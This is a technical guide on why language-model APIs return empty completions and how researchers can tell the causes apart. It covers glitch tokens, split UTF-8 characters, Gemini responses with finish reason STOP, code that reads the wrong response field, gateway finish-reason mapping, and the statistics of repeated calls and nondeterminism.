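A model can also generate a normal token that leaves no visible text. The token may be a space or line break that the caller's code trims, or it may hold only part of a character. UTF-8, the standard way to store text as bytes, uses one byte for an English letter, three for most Chinese characters and four for most emoji. Byte-pair encoding can split a character's bytes across tokens.

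Suppose a user asks for a single emoji, 😀, and sets an output cap of one token. UTF-8 stores this emoji as the bytes F0 9F 98 80. If the tokenizer has one token for the first three bytes and another for the last, the model needs two tokens to write it. With a cap of one, the server has only the first three bytes, which don't form a character. Depending on the software, it may return the replacement character �, drop the bytes, or wait for a fourth byte that never arrives. In the last two cases, the caller sees a blank answer.

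Other first tokens would give different results under the same cap:

| First token | Usual reason for stopping | Visible text | With a higher cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-of-turn token | Natural end | None | Still none |
| Line break | Output cap | None | The answer may follow |
| First three bytes of 😀 | Output cap | None or � | 😀 |
| "Yes" | Output cap | "Yes" | "Yes", perhaps with more text |

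A very low token cap can therefore make a response look blank even though the model has begun to answer. This is a risk in one-token tests on Chinese characters.

Some characters are invisible even when complete. Rumbelow and Watkins's list of odd tokens includes one with a zero-width space, which takes up no room on the screen. Python's `strip()` doesn't remove this character, so an answer made only of zero-width spaces would look blank, but a check for empty text wouldn't flag it.

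| Mechanism | Commercial APIs | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Glitch token causes a wrong or strange answer | Shown in several models | Shown in many models |
| Glitch token triggers an end token | One GPT-4o token, with no rate given | No case in these studies |
| Prompt text becomes a special token | No case in these studies | Shown in StarCoder2 |
| Special token appears in the output | Shown in a Mistral model | Possible in principle |
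| Incomplete character makes output undecodable | Possible in principle | Land and Bartolo note the risk |

### Testing a suspect string

A developer should check the finish reason first, since it would have explained the cartographer blanks at once. If it indicates a normal ending, the developer should count tokens next. OpenAI publishes its tokenizers, so a developer can see how they split a string. For other models, the developer can send a prompt with and without the string and compare the input counts in the usage records. If the string is the written form of a special token, a difference of zero suggests that the service removed it, a difference of one suggests that it became a real special token, and a difference of several suggests that it was treated as ordinary text. This assumes that the service counts tokens after any cleaning of the input.

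Respacing the string is usually the closest a caller can get to GlitchPatch. Tang and colleagues found that a model misidentified "fortawesome" as a fort-building game, but correctly identified it as an icon library when the name was written "fort awesome". The developer should send both versions many times. If 20 calls with the original string gave 8 blanks and 20 with the respaced string gave none, a difference that large would arise by chance about 3 times in 1,000. Replacing the string with an ordinary word is a weaker test because it also changes the meaning.

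The developer can also ask the model to repeat the string, along with some ordinary strings for comparison. If the model fails only on the suspect string, that suggests a glitch token but doesn't prove that the token caused the blank. Missing spaces are not good evidence, because models often drop a leading space even from normal tokens.

Finally, the developer can try models with different tokenizers. If unrelated models all return blanks, a glitch token is an unlikely cause. A normal answer from a model with the same tokenizer doesn't rule out a glitch token, because training also affects which tokens cause problems. Li and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B and 13B, which share a tokenizer, had only about a third of their glitch tokens in common.

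Open models can supply strings to test. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card, the gpt-oss tokenizer extends the one used for GPT-4o and o4-mini, so tokens that are under-trained in gpt-oss are reasonable to suspect in those models too. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (Finke, 2025) looks for clues in the gpt-oss weights. A commenter there warned that the size of an embedding depends on several factors, so each suspected token still needs testing on the model that returned the blank.

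## When does the service or the researcher's code lose the answer?

A model can write a complete answer that never reaches the researcher. The provider's service may drop the text or label it as something else, or the researcher's code may read the wrong field. The finish reason is often normal in these cases, so the result looks as if the model ended its turn immediately. Users of Google's developer forum reported many such empty completions from Gemini models in 2025 and 2026.

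### Gemini responses with the finish reason STOP

Google Cloud's *Class FinishReason (1.153.1)* defines `STOP` as a natural stopping point or a stop sequence set by the caller. In *Gemini 3 Pro Preview returns 0 text parts*, a developer posted these token counts from a response with that finish reason:

$$3{,}688 \text{ prompt} + 2{,}945 \text{ candidate} + 1{,}737 \text{ thinking} = 8{,}370 \text{ total}$$

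The response contained a single part, flagged as thinking. Google counts thinking tokens separately, so the 2,945 candidate tokens should be something else, enough for about 12,000 characters of English. The service may have dropped an answer or put it in the part marked as thinking. The developer had also let the model use Google Search, so some of the tokens may have been search requests. Reading the part marked as thinking would show whether it contains a mislabelled answer.

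The output cap was 65,536 tokens, so the model had not reached the limit. The developer got the same result at low and high thinking levels, with and without streaming, with and without JSON output, and in five Google Cloud projects.

Other blank responses with `STOP` have very different counts. *Gemini 3.0 Pro preview with empty response.text* describes video requests, *finishReason STOP but parts is missing inside candidate* describes a request with documents, and *Intermittent failure with FinishReason STOP* (Ram_Vemuri, 2025) describes a request for JSON. The last row of the table comes from a short test in *Gemini 2.5 Pro with empty response.text*, the longest of these forum threads.

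| Request | Prompt tokens | Thinking tokens | Candidate tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, with search | 3,688 | 1,737 | 2,945 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, five videos | Not given | 2,834 to 6,401 | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, documents | 12,875 | 13 | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, JSON | 2,104 | 111 | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, short test | 51 | None | None |

The token counts don't support the belief of the developer with the video requests that the service lost output the model had produced. They include no candidate tokens, and those for the 2.5 Pro responses include hardly any thinking tokens either. If the counts are right, there was no finished answer to lose, and either the model ended its turn very early or a server fault stopped it. Usage records can leave out text, but Ram_Vemuri's response arrived about 2.6 seconds after the program logged the request, which leaves little time for a long answer.

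The reported rates of blank responses range from 1% to 100%. The developer who sent video requests got 5 blanks in 500 requests, while the developer who sent documents got blanks on 70–80% of requests for almost two weeks. In *Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview*, a user of Gemini 3 Flash reported blanks on 20–30% of runs that required JSON, each after about 800 thinking tokens.

*Gemini 2.5 Pro with empty response.text* includes a log from a developer's program that split a job into nine pieces, then combined the results, retrying each step until it got an answer. Of its 27 calls, 14 came back blank, 3 failed with a 500 error and 10 succeeded. Every step eventually worked, one only after five blanks in a row, so the prompts alone can't explain the blanks.

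People usually post on a support forum because something has gone wrong, so these figures don't show how common the blanks were overall. In *Updates On the Gemini Api Issue*, Mohamed_Amine called 2.5 Pro nearly unusable, but another user replied that it was still giving valid output on a complicated task.

### What Google confirmed

Google acknowledged the blank responses from 2.5 Pro but did not explain them. A Google employee called them "a bit of a known issue" dating from the latest launch of the model, and said that something seemed to have changed recently. In *Empty Response from AI running my clients*, Ram_Vemuri and Elieser_Montalvo were both told that Google was working on a fix, but were given no date for it.

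Later posts in *Gemini 2.5 Pro with empty response.text* describe some improvement, followed by 503 errors and more empty responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash. A list of related topics in *this issue is happening for months* shows that the thread was still active in April 2026, with 238 replies.

When Mohamed_Amine complained that Google's status page showed no problems, Google replied that the page covers outages, which usually produce 503 errors. A status page without warnings is therefore not evidence that empty completions came from the model or the prompt.

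In *Gemini 3.5 Flash with streamGenerateContent + automatic function calling stops* (2026), a developer asked the model for a town's birth rate and let Google's Python library run the tools. The model called a search tool, which found the right dataset, but the stream then ended with `STOP` and an empty string. In June 2026, Google reproduced the problem in the library, said it was working on a fix, and recommended non-streaming requests in the meantime.

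### What users guessed

Many users tried to work out for themselves why 2.5 Pro returned blank responses. The table summarises four guesses from the main thread, mostly from one part about repeated prompts and another about system prompts and Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for running models.

| Guess | Observation in favour | Observation against |
|---|---|---|
| Google rejects repeated prompts | Adding a random ID helped some users | Others still got blanks |
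| System prompts trigger the fault | Moving the system prompt into the messages helped one developer | The workaround later stopped working |
| Google limits free accounts | Some users saw blanks only on the free tier | Paying users also got blanks |
| Only the Gemini API has the fault, not Vertex AI | Several users' blanks stopped after they moved to Vertex AI | Others got blanks on Vertex AI |

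A random fault makes almost any workaround look effective. The user who recommended adding an ID said that requests usually succeeded on the second or third try. If half of all calls come back blank at random, 87.5% of requests will succeed within three tries without any ID. To test the workaround, a developer would need to alternate between prompts with and without an ID and compare how often each kind comes back blank.

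*Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview* has the most informative comparison. A user who was extracting text from images ran the same code in parallel with two API keys from different paid accounts. The new key returned no blanks in 1,000 images and was five times as fast, while the old key returned hundreds of blanks. A difference this large suggests that Google handled the two accounts differently. But the developer with the 2,945 missing tokens got blanks in all five projects, so those blanks may have had a different cause.

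Two other explanations in the same thread are guesses, offered without evidence. One user told the original poster that the blanks were an "Internal Output Suppression event", in which a hidden check intercepts the answer. The same user told someone else that the cause was "Confidence Dropout", in which a model with low confidence returns nothing. A later user reported having "the Confidence Dropout issue as well", as if it were an established fault.

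### Blank text around tool calls

A response that calls a tool can have null text, according to OpenRouter's *API Reference*. The answer normally comes only after the caller's program runs the tool and sends back the result in a second request. A test script that makes only one request will record a blank before the model has answered. The finish reason for a response that calls a tool is `tool_calls` in OpenAI's format and `tool_use` in Anthropic's.

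A blank after the tool has run is harder to explain. The developer of an agent called Julius encountered this with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, on the hosting service Fireworks.ai. All the tool calls succeeded, but the final response had the finish reason `stop` and no text, so completed tasks looked like failures. The agent read the answer with this line of Rust code:

```rust
let final_text = response.text.clone().unwrap_or_default();
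```

The last function turns a missing value into an empty string, so the agent could not tell whether the text field was absent or blank. It also discards the rest of the response, which might show the cause. Kimi may have ended its turn after the tool result, as Claude sometimes does, or Fireworks may have put the answer in another field. The token counts and the full response would help to distinguish between these explanations.

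The developer changed the agent to show the most recent assistant message whenever the final text was empty. This gives the user something to read, but that message might only be "I'll look that up". In a study, the same fix would replace a blank with text that the model wrote earlier in the task. A researcher should store the blank and the earlier message separately.

### Code that reads the wrong part of a response

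Many false blanks come from code that expects the answer in a fixed position. A Claude response can begin with a thinking block, and the answer then comes second. The following Python code reads only the first block:

```python
# Returns "" if the first block contains thinking
first = response.content[0]
answer = getattr(first, "text", "")
```

A thinking block has no field called `text`, so the second line returns its default value, an empty string. Without that default, the program would crash, and the researcher would at least notice the mistake. The corrected version collects every text block and saves the evidence needed to explain a real blank:

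```python
answer = "".join(
    block.text for block in response.content if block.type == "text"
)
record = {
    "answer": answer,
    "stop_reason": response.stop_reason,
    "block_types": [block.type for block in response.content],
    "usage": response.usage,
}
```

If the response contains a thinking block followed by the text "Paris", the first version returns an empty string and the second returns "Paris".

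A sample in Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons* used the riskier approach of printing `response.content[0].text`, but Anthropic now loops over the blocks and checks their type. OpenAI warns that it is "not safe to assume" that the text is in the first item of a Responses API output, because tool calls and reasoning can come before it.

Models often draft an answer while they reason, so finding the right answer in a reasoning field doesn't prove that the service misplaced it. The evidence is stronger if the reasoning field contains a polished reply addressed to the user and the text field contains no reply.

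Some programs also hide blanks by retrying them. A bot called roomote, which writes code for the programming assistant Roo Code, proposed that the assistant automatically retry any Gemini response that contained only reasoning. The proposed change also added specific messages for blocks such as `SAFETY` and `RECITATION`, which the assistant had been reporting with one general error about missing messages. Automatic retries suit a programmer who wants an answer, but a researcher will undercount blanks unless the tool logs every attempt.

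### Broken streams and blank lines

The finish reason of a streamed answer comes near the end. In Anthropic's API, the stop reason is null at the start and is set in a later event, `message_delta`. If the connection breaks before that event, the program may have no text and no stop reason. *Gemini 2.5 Pro on Vertex sometimes returns empty string* describes a response with an empty text part and no finish reason. A broken connection may also explain that response. According to Google Cloud, an empty finish reason means that the model has not stopped generating, so the response was probably incomplete.

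A program can also throw away the finish reason of a stream that ended normally. In *Gemini API Empty Response Bug Report*, a developer was extracting company records from 50 scanned PDFs, and the same five files always came back blank. The code saved only the text from each piece of the stream. Google opened an investigation and said it should "~never return an empty response". The developer then suspected that very long reasoning had used up the output cap, and suggested that Google add an error message for such cases. The finish reason might have shown this, but the code never recorded it.

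A status code of 200 doesn't guarantee that generation succeeded. OpenRouter sends that code as soon as a provider accepts the request, before the model has generated anything, and can't change it afterwards. If the provider then fails, a non-streaming response contains an error object and no `choices` list. A program that checks only the status code and treats a missing list as empty text will wrongly record this failed request as an empty completion. OpenRouter also says that a model may generate nothing while it is starting up or the system is adding capacity, and recommends retrying or using a different provider.

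Some services send blank lines on purpose to keep the connection open. DeepSeek's *Rate Limit & Isolation* explains that a non-streaming request may receive a series of empty lines while it waits, and a streaming request receives `: keep-alive` comments. The empty lines don't affect a standard JSON parser, but a custom program that reads only the first line will record a blank. If the model hasn't started after 10 minutes, DeepSeek closes the connection, and a program that ignores the disconnection could save only these lines.

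### Blanks in JSON mode

JSON mode makes a model return valid JSON, which a program can read more reliably than ordinary text. DeepSeek's *JSON Output* warns that in this mode the API "may occasionally return empty content". DeepSeek says it is working on the problem and suggests changing the prompt, but doesn't say how often the problem occurs or what causes it.

The sample code on the same page passes the answer to Python's JSON reader, which raises an error if the text is empty or null. A researcher who catches that error and labels the response "invalid JSON" would count a blank as a formatting mistake by the model. The program should check for an empty answer before parsing it.

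Running the same prompt with JSON mode off can show whether the mode is involved. One user in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview* recommended JSON mode to prevent blanks, but another got blanks 20–30% of the time while requiring JSON. Neither reported comparing the same prompts with and without JSON mode.

### Finish reasons that change on the way

When a gateway converts a response to its own format, it can remove the best clue to why the completion is empty. OpenRouter maps all finish reasons to five values: `tool_calls`, `stop`, `length`, `content_filter` and `error`. It keeps the provider's original value in a separate field, `native_finish_reason`.

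LiteLLM's *Output* describes a more misleading conversion. LiteLLM, a library that gives developers a common format for many models, changes Gemini's `MALFORMED_FUNCTION_CALL` to `stop`. The original value means that the model produced a malformed tool call. A failed tool call with no text then looks like a normal end of turn. LiteLLM saves the original value under `provider_specific_fields`, but only when it differs from the converted one, so many programs will never check that field.

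A provider's own library can also fail to recognize finish reasons that its service returns. In *Gemini-3.6-flash returns HTTP 200 with no final text*, a developer combined web search with a tool for reading web pages. Short requests worked, but long research prompts with several web addresses consistently ended without an answer. Some of the responses had the finish reason `TOO_MANY_TOOL_CALLS`, which explains the missing answer, but Google's Python library warned that this was not a valid finish reason. Others had no candidates and no finish reason, so even the raw response did not show why the answer was missing.

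## How can a researcher tell the causes apart from outside?

A researcher without access to the model's weights can identify the cause of most empty completions by first saving the raw response, then reading the finish reason and the block fields, and then comparing the token counts with the visible text. New requests that change one thing at a time come last, because reading the saved response is free and often identifies the cause.

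### Saving the response

A single unlogged field can make it impossible to confirm the cause of an empty completion later. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, a 2026 test of whether models follow a required data format, Claude Sonnet 5 returned one empty completion with 4,096 output tokens, exactly the cap. Reasoning had probably used all of those tokens, but the program had not logged the stop reason, so the researchers could only say that the record was consistent with that explanation.

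The program should store the raw response body before any library converts it. It should also store the full request, the HTTP status, the response ID, and the times of the request and reply. When streaming, it should keep every event.

Automatic retries should be off, or each attempt should be logged separately. After MiniMax M2.5 returned blank responses, the *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* study turned off its client library's retries, reran only the affected calls, and kept both the failed and the replacement responses.

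Before the study begins, it is also worth checking that the program logs blocks correctly. In September 2025, Anthropic's documentation offered a test string that made the API return a refusal, but the current page no longer mentions the string, so a researcher can't rely on it. With any provider, the researcher can instead give the program an invented response with status 200, an empty content list and the stop reason `refusal`, and check what it logs. Anthropic's batch service needs a separate check because it marks refused requests as `succeeded`.

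### Reading the finish reason and the counts

A researcher should check the finish reason and block fields before the token counts, because the counts can be too similar to distinguish a block from a turn the model ended immediately. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's example of a blocked prompt lists no output tokens, and AWS's example of a refusal lists one. Claude uses two or three when it ends its turn immediately. The stop reason is `refusal` for a block and `end_turn` for an immediate ending.

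The next step is to look for output that the visible text doesn't explain. Let $O$ be the number of output tokens, $R$ the number of reasoning tokens and $V$ the number of tokens in the visible text. If the API includes reasoning in the output count, the unexplained remainder is

$$U = O - R - V$$

Google counts reasoning separately, so the remainder $U$ is the candidate count minus $V$. For a blank, $V = 0$ and $U$ is the whole candidate count. If $U$ is only a few tokens, the model probably didn't write an answer, although some usage records leave out blocked text. If $U$ is in the hundreds, the model probably wrote something that the caller didn't receive, such as a tool call or an answer.

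*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), a study of conversations about suicide, used token counts to classify its empty completions. It found 44 that had not reached the 5,000-token limit, 31 of them from Gemini 3.8 Flash. This rules out the limit as the cause of those 44 but doesn't identify the actual cause.

A blank finish reason is also evidence. In addition to the blanks from Gemini 3.1 Pro, *WirelessMathBench-XL* recorded 350 empty response bodies in 800 calls to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash and described the same failure.

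The table lists what each cause usually leaves behind. "Normal" means `stop`, `STOP` or `end_turn`.

| Cause | Finish reason | Token counts | Same request again | Confirming intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ending by chance | Normal | A few output tokens | Text almost always returns | Many repeats |
| Immediate ending due to the conversation | Normal | A few output tokens | Often blank | Remove the suspected feature |
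| Stop sequence | `stop_sequence` or normal | Small output count | Often blank | Remove the stop sequences |
| Reasoning used up the cap | `length`, `max_tokens` or `MAX_TOKENS` | Reasoning close to the cap | Varies with reasoning length | Raise the cap |
| Full context window | As above, or a separate value | Prompt and output fill the window | Usually blank | Shorten the prompt |
| Blocked prompt | `refusal`, or a block reason with no candidates | Zero or almost zero output | Usually blocked again | Paraphrase, or try another model |
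| Blocked answer | `refusal`, `content_filter`, `SAFETY` and others | Any, even zero | Often blocked again | Stream, to see how the answer began |
| Refusal in its own field | Normal | Match the refusal's length | Usually another refusal | Read the field |
| Glitch token | Probably normal | Probably a few output tokens | Often blank | Respace or replace the string |
| Text lost in delivery | Normal or missing | More output than the text explains | Varies | Read the raw body, then call the provider directly |
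| Server fault | Normal, missing or wrong | Low, zero or missing | Varies with time and account | Repeat at other times and from another account |

A retry is a weak test by itself, because getting text on the second attempt is consistent with several causes. Retrying can also bias the data. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a benchmark of answers to mental-health questions, kept blanks that had an explicit refusal stop reason, because retrying until a model complied would misrepresent how it behaves in use. It requested an answer again only when the connection or service had failed.

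### Changing one thing at a time

An intervention can appear to work because the service changed at the same time. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a study of legal multiple-choice tests, compared output caps of 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. With the higher cap, DeepSeek R1's missing answers fell from 13.1% to 1.9%, as one would expect from a model that averaged 1,363 output tokens per question. Pixtral Large's missing answers also fell, from 5.9% to 1.2%, but the cap had little to do with most of its earlier losses. Those were throttling errors, which a service returns when requests arrive too quickly, and the program had recorded them as unreadable answers.

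A researcher can guard against this by alternating between the old and new settings instead of finishing one before starting the other. A temporary fault then affects both about equally.

Raising the cap is most informative when the researcher tries several values. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran the open-weight model Qwen3-8B on 1,319 mathematics problems at seven caps, keeping everything else fixed. The share of answers that reached the cap was 100% at 64 tokens, 59.2% at 256, 3.0% at 512 and 0.2% at 1,024. If blank completions become rarer in a similar pattern as the cap rises, the cap is almost certainly the cause. In a separate run with reasoning turned on and a cap of 256, the average response had 256 reasoning tokens and no answer tokens.

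Retrying without raising the token cap may not reveal the cause. *STEMGym* (2026), a benchmark for operating electron microscopes, repeatedly got blank or cut-off responses from GPT-5 mini under a cap of 1,024 tokens, and every retry failed in the same way.

To change how much a model reasons, the researcher should use the effort setting rather than an instruction in the prompt. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, a line such as "answer directly without deliberating" usually stops Claude Fable 5.1 from thinking but doesn't stop Claude Fable 5.2 at medium effort or above. With a small token cap, the same prompt can therefore produce text from Claude Fable 5.1 and an empty completion from Claude Fable 5.2.

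Streaming can show whether the model had begun to answer before a block, or whether software is dropping text from non-streamed responses.

Calling the provider directly removes the gateway as a possible cause and can also reveal that a setting never took effect. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that temperature "will be ignored" for that model, so a researcher could run an entire temperature experiment through the gateway without the setting having any effect. By contrast, Anthropic's own API returns a 400 error for some temperature values with Claude Fable 5.2.

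Paraphrasing a prompt helps test whether its wording or its meaning triggers the blanks. If only the original wording produces them, the cause may be an unusual token or a filter that reacts to a particular phrase. If every paraphrase produces them but unrelated prompts of the same length and format don't, the subject or meaning matters. The "void" experiments need this comparison between paraphrases and unrelated prompts. Several paraphrases are better than one because any single rewording may also change the length of the reasoning.

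Even when wording strongly affects how often a model returns blanks, the cause can remain unclear. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of omissions in medical advice, presented the same cases as questions from either a physician or a member of the public. In one set of scored responses, GPT-5.2 returned 17 blanks to the physician's version and 1 to the other. A filter might have reacted to the clinical language, or that language might have led to longer reasoning that used up the 2,048-token output cap. Finish reasons and reasoning token counts could distinguish between these explanations.

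If blank responses come from the model ending its turn immediately, lowering the temperature shows whether the end-of-turn token is the most probable first token. Suppose that token has a 60% chance of coming first and one other token has the remaining 40%. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the blank rate from 60% to 69%, and at 0 every response is blank. If the end-of-turn token starts at 40% instead, lowering the temperature makes blanks rarer, and at 0 they disappear.

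Raising the temperature can also stop a model from looping. MiniMax M2.5 returned 27 blanks at temperature 0. When the researchers reran them at 1.0, the value the developer recommends, 25 became complete answers. The other two looped again in three separate attempts.

Many current models don't accept a temperature setting. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature from requests unless reasoning is off, and *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* found that GPT-5.6 rejects it on Bedrock. On other models, temperature may have no effect unless another setting changes too. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro produced identical sequences of actions in more than 99% of runs at temperature 0.7. Its outputs varied normally only after the researchers also set top-p to 0.95. A researcher can check whether the setting works by sending an ordinary prompt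 with many possible answers ten times at a high temperature. If all ten calls return the same text, it probably isn't working.

A researcher can send the same prompt to another model to see whether the prompt is causing the blanks. *The LALA Benchmark* lists the questions that got blank answers from each of four models: 6 for Fable, 7 for GPT-OSS, 2 for Gemma 26B and 22 for Ministral Base. Only question 251 appears on more than one list. If the questions alone caused the blanks, the lists should overlap much more.

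Changing the model can change other settings by accident. Claude Opus 5.5 uses medium effort by default and Claude Fable 5.2 uses high, so a researcher who switches between them without specifying effort changes both the model and the effort level. For open-weight models, a cleaner comparison is to run the same model at a different hosting company. Empty completions that disappear there point to the first company's software, settings or filters.

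### Reading the probability of an immediate ending

Log probabilities can show how close a model came to ending its turn, even when it wrote an answer. Some APIs return them for each generated token and for a few of the most probable alternatives. A log probability $\ell$ corresponds to a probability of

$$p = e^{\ell}$$

so a value of −2.3 means about 10%, and −9.2 means about 1 in 10,000. If the end-of-turn token appears among the alternatives to the first answer token with a value of −2.3, the prompt should produce a blank about once in ten calls at temperature 1. A single successful response can reveal this.

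A token's absence from the list of alternatives is weak evidence. The list is short, so a token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 will usually be missing, and a service may leave out special tokens altogether. A blank response may also contain no entries at all, because there was no visible token to report on.

Few of the newest reasoning models allow the test. OpenAI requires developers to remove log probabilities from GPT-6 requests unless the reasoning effort is `none`. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept `none`, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, and OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol do not either. Even where the test is possible, turning reasoning off changes the behaviour under study. Anthropic's example responses contain no field for log probabilities. Google Cloud's response format has fields for the chosen token and the top candidates at every step, but Google Cloud warns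 that the chosen token might not be among those candidates.

An open-weight model gives the full distribution. The researcher formats the prompt with the model's chat template, runs the model once, and reads the probability of every token at the first position of the answer. If $E$ is the set of tokens that end a turn, the probability of an immediate ending is

$$P(\text{blank} \mid x) = \sum_{e \in E} P(e \mid x)$$

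This takes one run even when the probability is 1 in 10,000, whereas measuring such a rate by sampling would take tens of thousands of calls. It doesn't cover responses that contain only a line break before the end token, which need a second calculation.

A reasoning model needs more work, because its answer begins only after the reasoning. The researcher can generate $N$ pieces of reasoning $r_1, \dots, r_N$ and average the probability of ending immediately after each one:

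$$\hat{P}(\text{blank} \mid x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{e \in E} P(e \mid x, r_i)$$

Suppose the probability is 0.0002 after each of 49 pieces of reasoning and 0.8 after a 50th. The average is about 0.016, and nearly all of it comes from the 50th piece, which the researcher can then read.

With local access, the researcher can also look at the output before software removes the special tokens. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that its evaluation script deletes everything from the end-of-response token onward, so an under-trained model that generates this token first appears to have written an empty string. The raw output would include that token and anything generated after it.

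These measurements apply to the open model, and a commercial model may behave differently. They are most useful when a company sells access to the same open model. If the model produces a blank once in 10,000 calls when run locally but once in 20 calls through the company's API, the difference must come from how the company runs the model, for instance its template or filters.

### How many calls are enough?

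Suppose that 30 independent calls with the same prompt all return blanks. If the true blank rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $p^{30}$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the lowest rate that the result leaves plausible:

$$p^{30} = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p = 0.05^{1/30} \approx 0.905$$

The researcher can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is above about 90%. The same calculation works in reverse if none of the 30 calls is blank:

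$$(1 - p)^{30} = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p \approx 0.095$$

If 30 calls return no empty completions, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%. For larger samples with no empty completions, the upper limit is close to 3 divided by the number of calls.

| Calls, all with text | Highest plausible blank rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The number of test calls matters most after an apparent fix. If a prompt used to return blanks 5% of the time, 30 calls in a row would all succeed about 21% of the time even if the fix did nothing. About 60 calls are needed before that chance falls below 5%.

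When the researcher compares two settings, the blank rate measured for each is uncertain. With 30 calls per setting, 12 blanks against 3 is fairly good evidence of a difference, because a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 1.5% of the time if the true rates were equal.

All of these figures assume independent calls. Calls in a study with different prompts usually aren't independent, since some prompts cause far more blanks than others. If they were, MiniMax M2.5's 27 blanks in 1,500 calls would give a plausible range of about 1.2% to 2.6% for the blank rate. But the blanks clustered by test item, and one coding item failed in every condition, so the rate on a new set of items could fall well outside that range. Likewise, thirty calls with one prompt measure the blank rate for that prompt, not for others on the same subject.

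### Why repeats at temperature 0 can still differ

At temperature 0, the server takes the most probable token every time, so repeated calls are not independent samples from the model's probabilities. Suppose the end-of-turn token has a probability of 20% and the next most likely token has 15%. At temperature 0, all 30 calls may come back blank, but at temperature 1 only about 6 would. The 90% limit from the previous calculation would then be badly wrong for temperature 1.

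Yet the repeats may not all match either. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. In an example from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1.

Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. A different order usually changes a token's score only in its last digits. That is enough to change the chosen token when the two highest scores are almost equal, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, and every later token then follows from a different text. A user can't see how busy the server is, so the variation looks random from outside.

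Thinking Machines sent the same question about Richard Feynman to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. When the company used software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. That software took 42 seconds instead of 26 in a test on a smaller model.

Other studies have found the same kind of variation, with different causes and sizes. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size, and almost eliminated the variation by using 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical prompts at temperature 0 and found that, on average, 24% of outputs from GPT-4o mini and 9% from Llama 3.1 8B were distinct.

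A provider can also change its software without changing the model. When Verma switched Qwen3-8B between two programs that do the same part of the calculation, 52% to 55% of the answers changed, compared with fewer than 1% when the same program was run again. A blank that appears or disappears from one week to the next therefore does not prove that the provider has updated the model.

Whether a blank recurs depends partly on how early repeated runs diverge. All 1,000 of Thinking Machines' answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. When a model ends its turn immediately, without reasoning, only the first token matters, so the blank should be very stable at temperature 0 unless the end-of-turn token is almost tied with another. A reasoning model may generate thousands of tokens before its answer, so its runs have many chances to diverge. Even at temperature 0, it could easily return a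 blank on one run and an answer on the next, because one run reasons for longer or reaches a different point before answering.

The provider's default temperature is usually the better choice for estimating a rate. The researcher should spread the calls over several hours or days, because 30 requests sent in a burst may all be affected by the same server load or temporary fault.

### Working through an ambiguous record

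The response below is an invented example. A researcher asked a reasoning model, through a gateway, to explain in one sentence why ice floats. The request had a cap of 4,000 tokens, no tools and no stop sequences.

```json
{
  "choices": [
    {
      "message": {
        "role": "assistant",
        "content": "",
        "refusal": null
      },
      "finish_reason": "stop"
    }
  ],
  "usage": {
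    "completion_tokens": 640,
    "completion_tokens_details": {
      "reasoning_tokens": 610
    }
  }
}
```

The model used far fewer tokens than its cap allowed, and no field indicates a block or a refusal. That leaves 640 − 610 = 30 tokens unexplained, which could be a short sentence or hidden formatting. The model may have finished reasoning and ended its turn, or it may have written an answer that later disappeared.

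The researcher sends the request 30 more times and gets 9 blanks, so the true blank rate is plausibly between 15% and 49%. The 21 responses with text have 24 to 38 tokens beyond the reasoning, and the 9 blanks have 25 to 37. If the model had ended its turn without answering, the blanks should have fewer of these tokens. The similar counts suggest that the model wrote a sentence each time, even when the response came back blank.

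Next, the researcher alternates 30 calls through the gateway with 30 direct calls to the provider, using the same settings. The gateway returns 10 blanks and the provider none. A difference this large would arise by chance in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such experiments.

That doesn't prove that the gateway lost the text, because it might be sending some requests to a different hosting company, so the researcher restricts it to the one used for the direct calls. The blanks continue, and the raw stream shows that the reasoning field in every blank response ends with a finished sentence about ice. In normal responses, that field stops before the answer.

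The researcher can conclude that the model answered and the gateway put the answer in the wrong field. This explains most of the blanks, but the direct calls could still have a blank rate of up to about 10%, so the provider may sometimes return blanks too.

### Causes that outside tests cannot separate

Some causes produce the same results in every test a caller can run. If a response has a normal finish reason, no reasoning and almost no output tokens, the model may have ended its turn, or the server may have failed and reported a normal ending. Without log probabilities, a caller can't tell a random fault from a low-probability ending, because both produce occasional blanks. The Gemini responses with `STOP` and no candidate tokens are ambiguous in this way.

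A filter that blocks text without reporting it is hard to distinguish from a model that has learned to end its turn on certain subjects. Both would produce blanks on the same prompts, even when the prompts are reworded. The researcher can tell which is responsible only if another host runs the same weights without the filter.

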